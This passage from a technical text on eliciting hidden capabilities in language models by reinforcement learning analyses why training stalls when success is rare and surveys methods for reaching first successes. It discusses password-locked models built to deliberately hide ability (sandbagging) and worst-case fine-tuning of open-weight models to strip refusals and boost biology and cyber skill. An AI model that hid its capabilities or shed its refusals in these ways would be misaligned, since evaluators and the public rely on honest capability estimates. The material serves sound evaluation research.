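Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their set-up probably made exploration easier than it would be in a real case. They first fine-tuned Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task. The locked model then learned to imitate this improved Pythia-1B. Its answers were mostly bad, but they were attempts at the task, and a few were correct by luck. A model with a naturally hidden capability may never make such attempts, in which case RL would have nothing to reinforce.

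The set-up is partly artificial, because developers normally fine-tune on large numbers of demonstrations before they start RL, and for many tasks somebody can at least write a poor answer. It is more realistic for a hard open conjecture, where a poor answer would be an attempted proof that fails. Training on failed proofs might teach a model to write in the style of a proof, but it is much less clear that it would lead to an occasional correct proof, as Pythia-1B's coding attempts led to occasional correct code.

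The graders also had reference answers, which an evaluator of superhuman tasks would lack. The coding grader compared a program's output with known correct output, and the explanation grader compared each explanation with GPT-4's. So although the training used no demonstrations, it still depended on reference answers, which proof checkers are unusual in not needing.

Even with these advantages, the researchers describe RL as somewhat less reliable than good demonstrations. They add that an evaluator may need the RL expertise of a large AI company for more complex behaviour.

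### Routes that people do not take

One objection to Hubinger's ranking of RL below fine-tuning on demonstrations is that RL can be the better test even when people can do the task. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can score three million points in eight hours at the arcade game Q\*bert. Expert players might need many difficult skills to do it. A model trained on recordings of their games has to learn all of those skills, and if it can't, the evaluator will conclude that the model can't score three million points.

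But Q\*bert has a bug, which an evolutionary algorithm called Canonical ES discovered. RL might lead the model to the same bug, which would give it a huge score without most of the skills that people rely on. In that case, the model was able to score three million points all along, and only the human way of reaching that score was too hard for it.

Whether this counts as a success depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. Fine-tuning on human play tests whether the model can do what people do, while RL tests whether it can get the result by any method. An evaluator who wants to know if a model could take over a programmer's job will care about the first, and probably won't be impressed by a trick that works in one test. But if the concern is that a model could break into a computer network, any method that works matters, including one that no human attacker would think of. The objection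 is therefore strong for dangerous capabilities, as long as the trick would also work outside the test and doesn't just fool the grader.

The argument also depends on the search succeeding. Q\*bert awards points frequently, so a player who finds part of a good strategy usually sees the score go up. A task that rewards only complete success provides no reward for partial progress. The password experiments can't show how often RL finds new strategies, because the researchers had trained the recovered behaviour into the model.

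### Estimating the worst case for an open model

AI developers have a practical reason to use RL in this way before they release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The model may refuse harmful requests when it is released, but users can train the refusals away or train it to be better at something dangerous. Testing only the released version will not show what the model can do after either kind of training.

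In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make OpenAI's open model gpt-oss by retraining it. They assumed the attacker had strong technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a similar model from scratch. Acting as the attacker, they started from a nearly finished version of the model and used OpenAI's own RL methods to stop it refusing and to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They compared its performance with that of three other open models and o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time.

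On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be under the "High" risk level in its safety framework. In biology it did somewhat better than the other open models, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do. In cybersecurity the extra training made no clear difference. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

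The comparison with the other open models is cautious. Only gpt-oss had the extra training, and the others might also have improved with it, so the study if anything overstates how much gpt-oss adds. It is harder to know whether the training brought out everything gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues accept that it may not have, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

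The retrained model might have failed to improve at cybersecurity because it was already near its limit, which is plausible because gpt-oss had been through a great deal of RL before the study began. But Wallace and colleagues report that most of its failures had little to do with cybersecurity. For instance, it managed its time badly and gave up too early on approaches that were working. Those sound like problems a better set-up might partly fix, and the researchers cite other studies in which more elaborate software for running agents did help.

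METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under an agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. It made 17 recommendations, and by OpenAI's count the company adopted nine. One of them was to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability, because scores alone don't distinguish the two. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to provide clear criteria for what counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model scored below o3, but they can't check how close either model came to the thresholds. METR's recommendations were also limited to what OpenAI could do within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

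A later test, described in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), builds on OpenAI's approach but goes less far. The company fine-tuned its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found that they offered no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models. This is good evidence about what happens when someone removes the refusals. But Thinking Machines does not describe any training to improve the models' dangerous skills, so its test is weaker evidence than OpenAI's about what a determined attacker could do.

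Meta's evaluation of Muse Glimmer, an open model from August 2026, was even further from a worst-case test. The model card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes no hostile fine-tuning and refers to a separate report for its methods. In chemistry and biology, Meta compared Muse Glimmer's benchmark scores with those of other open models and found it about average for its size. For cybersecurity and loss of control, Meta inferred that the risk was moderate or lower because a stronger Meta model had received that rating. The inference is reasonable if both models have had equally thorough elicitation, but a weak test of the stronger model would make both look safe.

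When Meta released an earlier open model, Code World Model, it said it had left out hostile fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But such a user may not need to be one. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already retrained many open models to stop refusing and put the results online for anyone to download.

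## Why reinforcement learning stalls when success is very rare

Reinforcement learning nearly always failed on the password-locked models that produced gibberish, because random tokens almost never form a correct answer and so almost never earn a reward. This is an extreme case of the exploration bottleneck, but a model that makes sensible attempts at a very hard problem can also succeed too rarely to learn.

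### The odds of seeing a success

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and each training step samples a group of *G* rollouts. The chance that the group contains at least one success is pass@k with *G* in place of *k*:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^G.$$

The first success takes 1/*p* rollouts on average. The last column of the table shows what those rollouts would cost at $300 each, the limit in the Erdős test.

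| Success rate *p* | Chance that a group of eight contains a success | Average number of rollouts to the first success | Cost at $300 per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 | $3,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 1,000,000 | $300 million |

If a model succeeds on one rollout in a thousand, only about one in 125 groups of eight rollouts contains a success. With a success rate of *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* rollouts only on average, so an evaluator who runs exactly that many still has about a 37% chance of seeing no success.

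When every rollout in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, point out that putting more problems in each batch or training for longer doesn't help with a problem while its rollouts keep failing. To save computing, many training set-ups discard groups in which every rollout fails, so the hardest problems drop out of training.

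Larger groups don't reduce the compute needed to find a success either. When *p* is 0.001, a group of 1,000 rollouts has a 63% chance of containing a success, but 125 groups of eight use the same compute and have the same chance between them.

Expert iteration has the same problem. Each run by Greenblatt and colleagues included 32,000 attempts. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a run would produce about 32 correct answers even if the model never improved. At one in a million, it would most likely produce none, and the model would train only on a random selection of its own wrong answers.

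The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of model. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to draw solutions to mazes and puzzles. They found that where full success was rare, most samples scored zero, so the scores within a group differed too little for the model to learn much.

### Slow learning even with unlimited rollouts

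Bad luck in sampling is only part of the problem. Reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction that raises the success rate fastest, and by ordinary calculus

$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p.$$

The factor *p* on the right makes the push towards success weak when success is rare, even with an average over infinitely many rollouts.

A toy model shows how much this matters. Suppose the model has a single adjustable number θ, and its success rate is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The slope of *p* with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*). A small training step moves θ in proportion to that slope, and the change in *p* is then proportional to the slope squared. At *p* = 0.5 this gives 0.0625, but at *p* = 0.001 it gives about 0.000001, so progress is some 60,000 times slower. Starting from a success rate of 0.1%, the climb to 50% goes like this:

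| Success rate | Share of the total training time used so far |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 100% |

The model makes almost no progress for the first nine tenths of this run and then improves suddenly, although the rule for updating it never changes. The exact timings mean little for real models, because they have billions of parameters and many training recipes rescale the advantages to give rare successes more weight. But the run is still a reason to expect learning curves on hard problems to start flat and steepen later.

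### Long tasks

Success rates fall quickly as the number of steps in a task grows. If a model gets each step right half the time and any mistake is fatal, it completes a ten-step task with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, and a twenty-step task with probability about one in a million. Greater reliability per step slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. At 90% per step, a model finishes ten steps 35% of the time but a hundred steps only about 0.003% of the time.

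In this example, the model gets half of the steps right, so if the grader scored each step separately, there would be plenty of successes to reinforce. A sparse reward gives no credit for partial success, so a rollout that fails at step nine scores the same as one that fails at step one.

The calculation is too pessimistic for models that can catch their own mistakes. A model that sees one approach fail can go back and try another within the same attempt, as current reasoning models often do. The calculation is probably more accurate when a step is irreversible, or when the model doesn't notice a mistake in a proof.

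The best-known case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down again, get past a rolling skull, and climb up to a key. The player earns no points along the way and loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score alone. It reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score in more than half of them, but it scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN explored mainly by pressing a random button now and then, and random presses hardly ever lead to the key.

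The main difficulty for early reinforcement learning programs in *Montezuma's Revenge* was finding the first points. Their scores of zero looked like a sign that such programs couldn't play the game, but later programs that explored better scored far more than people do. One of these was Go-Explore, which returns to promising places it has already reached.

### How much depends on the starting model

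A language model starts from what it has already learned, so *p* may be far higher than random guessing would give. Theorists have tried to work out how much reinforcement learning depends on this head start.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the head start by *coverage*, meaning how much probability the starting model already gives to good answers. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let $\pi^*$ be the best model that training could arrive at. They prove that the number of answers any algorithm has to sample is, up to a constant factor, at least

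$$\min\left\{ \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)},\; e^{R/\beta} \right\}.$$

The ratio is large when the best model often gives an answer that the starting model rarely gives. If the best model always gives one particular proof and the starting model writes that proof one time in a million, the ratio is a million, which is 1/*p* again. The other term matters because training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. *R* is the largest possible reward. A strong penalty keeps even the best permitted model close to the starting one, so there is less to find through exploration.

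The bound applies to sampling, which takes most of the computing, but not to grading. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm can need only a modest number of *graded* answers, even if coverage is poor, by choosing carefully which answers to send to the grader. That would be valuable if grading were the main expense, as it is when experts have to read each proof. It would save little in the Erdős test, where producing a single attempt could cost $300.

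The saving relies on a strong assumption, that a known list of features describes every answer well enough for a score on one answer to be informative about others. Without it, the number of answers that need grading can also become very large. A later paper, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), proves that if an algorithm can only sample answers and submit them to a grader that judges finished work, the number of graded answers has to grow at least in proportion to the coverage ratio. The proof considers a case where a small set of correct answers is hidden at random among a huge number of equally likely ones. If the algorithm grades fewer than a fortieth as many answers as the ratio, it has at most a one-in-four chance of finding a correct one, and until it does, it has little information to guide its search.

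*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a version of the training that AI companies mostly use, which neither of these results covers. It uses a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of graded attempts needed to make the answer reliable grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. That is manageable when α is one in a hundred. But if the model is hardly better than random on a prompt, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, and the number of attempts may grow exponentially.

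Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also show that a grader that checks the answer so far after every token can get around the barrier. The training needed then grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length instead of exponentially. In their simulation, when the model started with almost no chance of answering a prompt correctly, token-by-token rewards improved its chances, but final-answer rewards did not. For most open problems, though, nobody knows how to check whether a half-finished proof is on the right track.

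These are worst-case results in simplified settings, and real problems are easier in two ways. A theorem usually has many acceptable proofs, so *p* is the total probability of producing any of them, and what a model learns on one problem may raise *p* on another. But the bounds do show that no training algorithm can work on every task however weak the starting model is.

### Attempts to force more variety

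If the model keeps failing in the same way, an obvious response is to make it try more varied things. Qu and colleagues tested three standard ways of doing this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. Even on DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used set of mathematics training problems, the model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in 32 attempts at each.

For their experiments, Qu and colleagues collected 256 harder problems that the model had failed on all 128 attempts. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt when selecting these problems, because an easy problem can look hard if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes.

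They first added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of the next token uncertain. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts stayed about the same as in ordinary training, and the model's uncertainty grew out of control early in the run and never came back down. An entropy bonus rewards any kind of variety, so a model can get it by writing nonsense.

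Qu and colleagues then loosened the clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. A rare success is likely to contain tokens that the model seldom chooses, so the limit may prevent the model from learning much from it. But loosening the limit also made the model more random without solving noticeably more problems. They think that one large update towards a rare success weakens the model's confidence in its usual tokens without properly teaching it the successful answer.

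The third method changed the goal from pass@1 to pass@k, so that training aims for at least one success in *k* attempts. This is meant to stop the model from settling on a single approach. It did worse than ordinary training, and larger values of *k* did worse still. The formula for pass@k makes the result less surprising. Its slope is

$$\nabla\, \text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p,$$

which is about *k* times the ordinary slope when *p* is tiny. Multiplying by *k* can't help when every rollout fails, because the estimated slope is then zero. When a rollout does succeed, the method also gives some credit to the failures alongside it, which makes the success stand out less.

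Mixing in easier problems didn't help either. Qu and colleagues instead show the model the beginning of a human solution during training.

Their results also suggest that the stall was only partial. When they retested the original model on the hard problems, its average success rate was 0.57%. After ordinary reinforcement learning on those problems alone, the average was 13.6%, and pass@16 had risen from 7% to 33%. So the problems selected by 128 failures were ones the model rarely solved, and some were within its reach. At an average of 0.57%, up to one group of eight in 22 would contain a success, or up to about 11 problems in each pass through the 256. Those few successes were evidently enough for the model to start learning on some problems. The experiments are good evidence that these three methods don't find first successes any faster for this model. They are weaker evidence about problems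 where the true success rate is one in a million, on which the model would probably not have improved at all.

### A run that stayed flat

In software repair, success is rare and tasks are long. SWE-bench is a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, and its grader runs each project's tests to check whether the model fixed the bug. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench. The later runs used about 280 bugs. In each rollout, the model had around ten turns of running commands and editing files.

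The first run rewarded only passing tests. It collapsed within about 30 steps, and the model ended up writing answers about four tokens long. Verma then changed the training settings from one run to the next until the sixth run reached step 146 without collapsing. The model still did not learn in that run. Its average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

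Verma's explanation is that nearly every group consisted entirely of failures. But a success rate of 5% isn't very low by the standards of the table above. If the rate were the same for every bug, about a third of groups of eight would contain a success. The explanation is more plausible if the successes came from a few easy bugs, and the highest rewards did keep coming from the same bugs. Passing some test is also easier than fixing the bug, so the rate of real repairs was presumably lower than 5%.

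Verma had also added partial rewards for actions such as running commands and producing edits, so the advantages weren't all zero and the model had something to learn from in every group. It learned to perform the rewarded actions without fixing more bugs. The flat score had at least three possible causes: too few real successes, partial rewards that encouraged activity rather than repairs, and, as Verma suggests, a model too small to reliably repair bugs across a whole project. Any of these could produce the same curve, and the book covers only one person's runs, with no repeats of this one, so it can't establish which mattered most. An evaluator who saw only the curve would have had little basis for concluding that the model lacked the ability.

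### From never solved to solved

When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, it often received no reward until one attempt succeeded by chance, and then it learned quickly. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at whether anything in the failed attempts predicts that first success.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps in a row, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. Repeating the problems let them see when each one went from unsolved to solved. They went back to the step where the most problems became solved and continued training from there more than once, changing only the randomness of the sampling. They then sorted the failed rollouts by whether the model later solved the problem.

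In failed attempts at problems it later solved, the model stayed uncertain for longer near the beginning than in failed attempts at problems that remained unsolved, where it tended to commit to an approach early. Zhu and colleagues measure this by dividing the average number of plausible next tokens in the first 20% of an attempt by the average over the whole attempt. A high ratio means that the model was still choosing between approaches when it started, which gives it more chances to find a good one next time.

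The signal seems to be real but weak. In a separate check on programming problems with another model, the researchers compared 83 cases in which a problem became solved with 550 in which it didn't. A randomly chosen case from the first group had a higher ratio than one from the second about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers used a slightly different measure for code, and they chose the length of the opening section that best separated the two groups on the same data.

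Their comparison between two continued runs is weaker still. They call one the good run because it had a higher ratio and solved more new problems, but it solved only 120, compared with 117.67 in the other run, averaged over three repeats. The good run also lost 116 previously solvable problems, compared with 102.67 in the other. Its net gain on the training problems was therefore smaller, at 4 compared with 15, although it did better on most of the test problems.

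The large number of losses suggests that much of the movement is due to chance. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. A problem with a steady success rate of 1% passes that test 47% of the time, so it can flip between unsolved and solved even if the model doesn't change. Early uncertainty may partly be a sign that the model could already solve a problem occasionally.

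### Learning from failures alone

Zhu and colleagues used the signal to build a training method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO). When a group of rollouts contains a success, NAPO works like ordinary training. When every rollout fails, ordinary training would give each one an advantage of zero, but NAPO gives each one an advantage between 0 and −1. The rollouts with the most early uncertainty get the largest penalties.

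The rationale for punishing the most promising failures hardest is that a penalty barely changes a model's behaviour when it is nearly certain of its next token, but when several tokens are plausible, penalising the one it chose makes the others more likely. The update still contains no information about what a correct answer looks like. It moves the model away from the failed attempt, which helps only if there is something better nearby.

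The main results are for 256 attempts per problem, compared with the same training without the penalties:

| Test | Ordinary training | NAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 competition problems) | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Math-Beyond | 33.7% | 35.9% |

The gains on the two AIME tests were three problems and two problems. NAPO beat a control run that gave every failure the same small penalty by 17.5 percentage points on AIME 2024, so ranking the failures does seem to matter. But Zhu and colleagues repeated only the testing, four times on the same trained models, and they acknowledge that this can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. With Llama-3.1-8B, NAPO did better than ordinary training on AIME 2024 but worse on AIME 2025.

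They also mention a limitation that matters more to an evaluator. If a model rarely comes close to a correct answer, early uncertainty may not be enough to tell useful failures from useless ones. This may well happen when a model works on an open conjecture.

### When to stop a run

Evaluators tend to stop training when the score levels off. This is sensible if the score has been rising, but when rewards are sparse, the score can stay at zero from the start, whether the model can't do the task or does it only very rarely.

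Before the first success, plain reinforcement learning on a single problem doesn't change the model, so step 100 has the same odds of success as step 1. At eight rollouts per step, 100 steps without a success amount to 800 failed attempts by the original model. If the true success rate is one in a thousand, there is a 45% chance that 800 attempts all fail. The evaluator could instead sample answers from the original model, which is simpler and takes less compute than training, and start training once one succeeds.

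A run with many problems is different, because successes on some of them change the model and may raise or lower its chances on the rest. The measure to watch here is the number of problems with at least one success, which shows a first success on a new problem immediately. The average score hides it, because with 1,024 problems and eight rollouts each, one success raises the average by about 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice on a graph.

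Stopping at the first success is also a mistake. In the toy model, doubling the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes half of the training time, and the rate is then still too low to show up in most tests. Solved problems can also become unsolved again, so an evaluator would want to see repeated successes before treating a result as settled.

No budget allows an indefinite run, so an evaluator can decide beforehand how rare a success would still matter, then run several times 1/*p* rollouts, where *p* is that success rate. For a model that might break into a computer network, one success in a thousand attempts could matter a great deal, because an attacker can try a thousand times. A run of 800 attempts would be too short to test for that rate, even if the curve had flattened.

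## Methods for reaching the first success

An evaluator who wants a first success can either run more rollouts or try to raise the success rate *p*. If *p* is one in a million, only raising it is realistic. Researchers have done this by starting the model closer to the answer, giving credit for partial progress, adding easier problems and suggesting approaches to try. Most of this work uses problems that somebody has already solved. Several of the methods also use the solution, which doesn't exist for a task beyond human ability.

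### Starting partway through a solution

A long task is much easier to complete from near the end than from the beginning. The model in the earlier example, which completed a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, would succeed half the time if it started after the ninth step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes R3, a method that starts the model near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point back as the model learns, so the model never has to complete many unfamiliar steps before it reaches a reward.

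Qu and colleagues keep the starting point fixed. Their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), cuts a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points and looks for the shortest opening from which the untrained model reaches the right answer at least once. If no opening works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on an equal mix of two versions of each problem, the plain one and one that adds the opening and an instruction to build on it. Training reinforces only what the model itself writes, so the model doesn't learn to copy the human text.

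It isn't obvious why practice with a hint should help without one. Suppose that an unaided attempt reaches some useful intermediate point with probability *r*, and that the model finishes from there with probability *q*. If every solution goes through that point,

$$p = r \times q.$$

If *r* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 100, the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. When the opening takes it straight to the useful point, it succeeds once in 100 attempts, frequently enough for RL to work with. If training then raises *q* to 1 in 2, unaided attempts succeed once in 2,000, even though the model has become no better at finding the useful point.

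Qu and colleagues think that backtracking also helps. A reasoning model often reworks the opening it was given as a hint, so it also practises from points it might reach unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the opening. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

The table shows their main results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. AIME and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for school students. The "easy" problems are those the untrained model solved about 30% of the time.

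| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| The same, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, with openings | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
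| The same, with openings | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

The model trained on the hard problems, so some of its gain on them may come from remembering the hints. The competition results are better evidence. On HMMT, training on hard problems with the openings scored nearly seven points higher than training on hard problems alone. On AIME, which is easier, the openings made no real difference once the training included 1,000 easy problems.

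Supervised fine-tuning on the same human solutions, in full, left the model at 2.0% on the hard problems and lowered its AIME score to 33.9%, well below its original score. An evaluator who has a few expert solutions may therefore find them more useful as starting points for the model's own attempts than as examples for it to imitate.

An open conjecture has no known solution from which to take an opening. Mathematicians may have a promising first step, but they can't tell whether it leads to a solution, and POPE can only choose an opening after seeing the model succeed from it. An evaluator could instead use POPE to train the model on solved problems, then test it on open ones without hints. The HMMT result suggests that some of the benefit would carry over to new problems, but people can solve every problem in HMMT.

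### Returning to saved states

Go-Explore, the program that did so well at *Montezuma's Revenge*, finds its own starting points. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, blame two faults for the failures of earlier programs. A program would find a promising area, switch to another and lose the way back. It also kept making random moves on the way to places it had already reached, so it often didn't get there. Go-Explore avoids both by keeping an archive of game states and repeating four steps:

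1. It picks a state from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It restores the game to exactly that state.
3. It makes random moves from there.
4. It saves any state that looks new, and replaces an old one if it has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to it.

Go-Explore decides whether a state is new by shrinking the screen to a tiny grey image and treating states with the same image as the same place. The search produces a fixed sequence of moves, which would fail if the game varied at all. In a second stage, the program therefore learns to play under varying conditions, using its own best sequences in place of human demonstrations.

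Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier program and 4,753 for an average person. On *Pitfall*, where earlier programs had scored nothing, it averaged 6,954. Ecoffet and colleagues then defined a place by the character's position and the items it was carrying instead of by the shrunken image. With that change, the average on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to over 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. How well the search works therefore depends heavily on how the program tells states apart.

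The main obstacle to using the method on language models is recognizing when two states are essentially the same. Two half-finished proofs can differ in every word and still follow the same idea. Lean helps a little, since it lists what remains to be proved after each step. The method's random moves would also have to be replaced, because random tokens almost never lead to a new state worth saving. Restoring a state is usually easy, because a model can continue from any text it has already written and an evaluator can save a copy of a virtual computer, but some tasks can't be restored, such as negotiating with a person.

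In robotics, researchers can create useful states that no attempt has reached. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) train simulated robot arms to do jobs such as screwing a leg into a table. They place the object at its goal and dislodge it with small random forces to produce a supply of nearly finished assemblies. The robot starts some attempts from these assemblies and others with the object in its grip, within reach or elsewhere on the work surface. It also gets some reward for moving the object closer to the goal.

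The method needs no demonstrations. The user only specifies the object, the goal positions and the area where the robot may work. In one task, the robot learned to flip a drawer over repeatedly and push it into its cabinet without getting a firm grip on it, a strategy that a person demonstrating the task probably wouldn't have thought of.

These methods all work because the goal is known and a simulator can produce states close to it. Mathematics has no good equivalent, because a lemma from which a conjecture would follow in one line is easy to write down but may be false, or as hard to prove as the conjecture.

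### Credit for partial progress

Partial credit changes the reward but keeps the same starting point. In programming, a grader can give credit for each test a program passes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists a method, DELTA-Code, that starts with this per-test credit and later rewards only programs that pass every test. This approach requires tests that a program can pass separately, but it doesn't require an existing solution. Proofs rarely come with such tests.

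Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, use a reference solution to measure progress. The model being trained sees only the problem. A second model, the judge, compares the attempt with the reference and gives it a score from 1 to 5, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. One version of the method scores whole attempts. The other scores an attempt at several points and rewards each segment by the change in score,

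$$A_t = s_t - s_{t-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the judge's score for the attempt up to the end of segment *t*. (The first segment has no earlier score, so they use $s_1$ minus the final score.) A useful step therefore earns credit even if the attempt goes wrong later. After this stage, the model moves on to ordinary RL with a reward only for correct final answers.

Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems it had failed in all 64 attempts. The number of unsolved problems fell fastest when the judge scored segments and slowest with ordinary RL. The model scored 51.4% on AIME 2026 before training. After both stages, it reached 63.4% with segment scores, 61.7% with whole-attempt scores, and 58.8% when both stages used ordinary RL.

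They argue that partial credit widens the range of problems the model can solve at all. Their pass@16 figures support this only weakly. After the first stage, pass@16 rose from 80.3% to about 81% on AIME 2026, and from 68.4% to between 69.8% and 71.5% on HMMT.

The judge is much less accurate without the right reference. Xiang and colleagues measured how often it gave a high score to a wrong attempt and how often it gave a low score to a correct one, then averaged the two error rates. Random guessing would give 50%. In mathematics, a judge with four billion parameters had an average error rate of 17.8% with the right reference, 39.2% with no reference, and 50.4% with the solution to a different problem. A larger judge, with 14 billion parameters, still had an error rate of 38.5% without a reference.

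References made little difference to the judge on programming tasks. But training with the judge's scores raised a larger model's result on a programming benchmark from 36.5% to only 41.9%, while ordinary RL, which scored the code by running it, reached 55.0%.

Xiang and colleagues name the need for references as a limitation. Because only the first stage uses references, an evaluator can partly get around this by training first on solved problems with a judge, then on unsolved problems with Lean as the grader. Nobody has shown that this leads to first successes on problems beyond human ability.

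### Easier versions of the task

Other partial-credit schemes don't need references, but they can fail completely if the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several methods on a puzzle about a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. Given a list of connections, the model has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never managed this. A model that could follow a branch without mistakes would be right one time in ten by choosing a branch at random, so Qwen presumably had trouble following branches.

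Prakash and Buvanesh tried VinePPO, which continues an attempt several times from before and after each step and credits the step with any improvement in the success rate. If every continuation fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit. They also tried Progress Rewards, which has a different model write the continuations. With helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles, many steps earned credit, but the model in training still learned nothing and often ended up repeating characters. A method that encourages varied attempts also failed.

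They then kept ordinary RL but replaced half of the hard puzzles with easier ones that had five branches of five points each. The model learned to solve both kinds. But not every kind of easier puzzle worked. With two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and stop. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list. Neither habit helps on a network of ten long branches. When they mixed all three kinds of easier puzzle with the hard one, the model solved the hard one again, so they advise including every difficulty available.

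Qu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. As the table above shows, adding 256 easy problems cut the average success rate on the hard ones from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 cut it to 2.2%. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first but levelled off sooner. Dilution may explain some of the drop, because hard problems make up only a fifth of the larger mixture and so probably got fewer rollouts.

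*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) explains why an RL program tends to learn one thing at a time, with long plateaus in between, even when learning several things together would be faster. The program produces its own training data, so whatever it already does well supplies most of the reward and most of the learning.

A small calculation shows how an easy problem can either help or hurt. Let $g_e$ and $g_h$ be the gradients of the success rates on an easy and a hard problem. Training moves the model in the direction $g_e + g_h$, so the success rate on the hard problem changes in proportion to

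$$g_h \cdot (g_e + g_h) = \|g_h\|^2 + \|g_h\|\,\|g_e\| \cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. In the toy model from the previous section, a gradient has size *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an easy problem with a success rate of one half and about 0.001 for a hard one with a rate of one in a thousand. The right-hand side is then about 0.000001 + 0.00025 cos φ. If the two problems call for slightly similar changes, with a cosine of 0.1, the hard problem improves about 26 times faster than it would alone. If they conflict even slightly, with a cosine below −0.004, it gets worse.

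Qu and colleagues saw something like this when they trained on just one easy and one hard problem. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one a great deal. A related one did much less harm, and may have helped. (Their text describes it as slightly faster than training on the hard problem alone, but a figure caption describes it as much slower.)

The easy and hard versions of the network puzzle require almost the same skill. The helper that solved about 65% of the hard puzzles had trained only on the version with five branches of five points. Randomly chosen competition problems have much less in common, and practice on a geometry problem may not help much with one about prime numbers.

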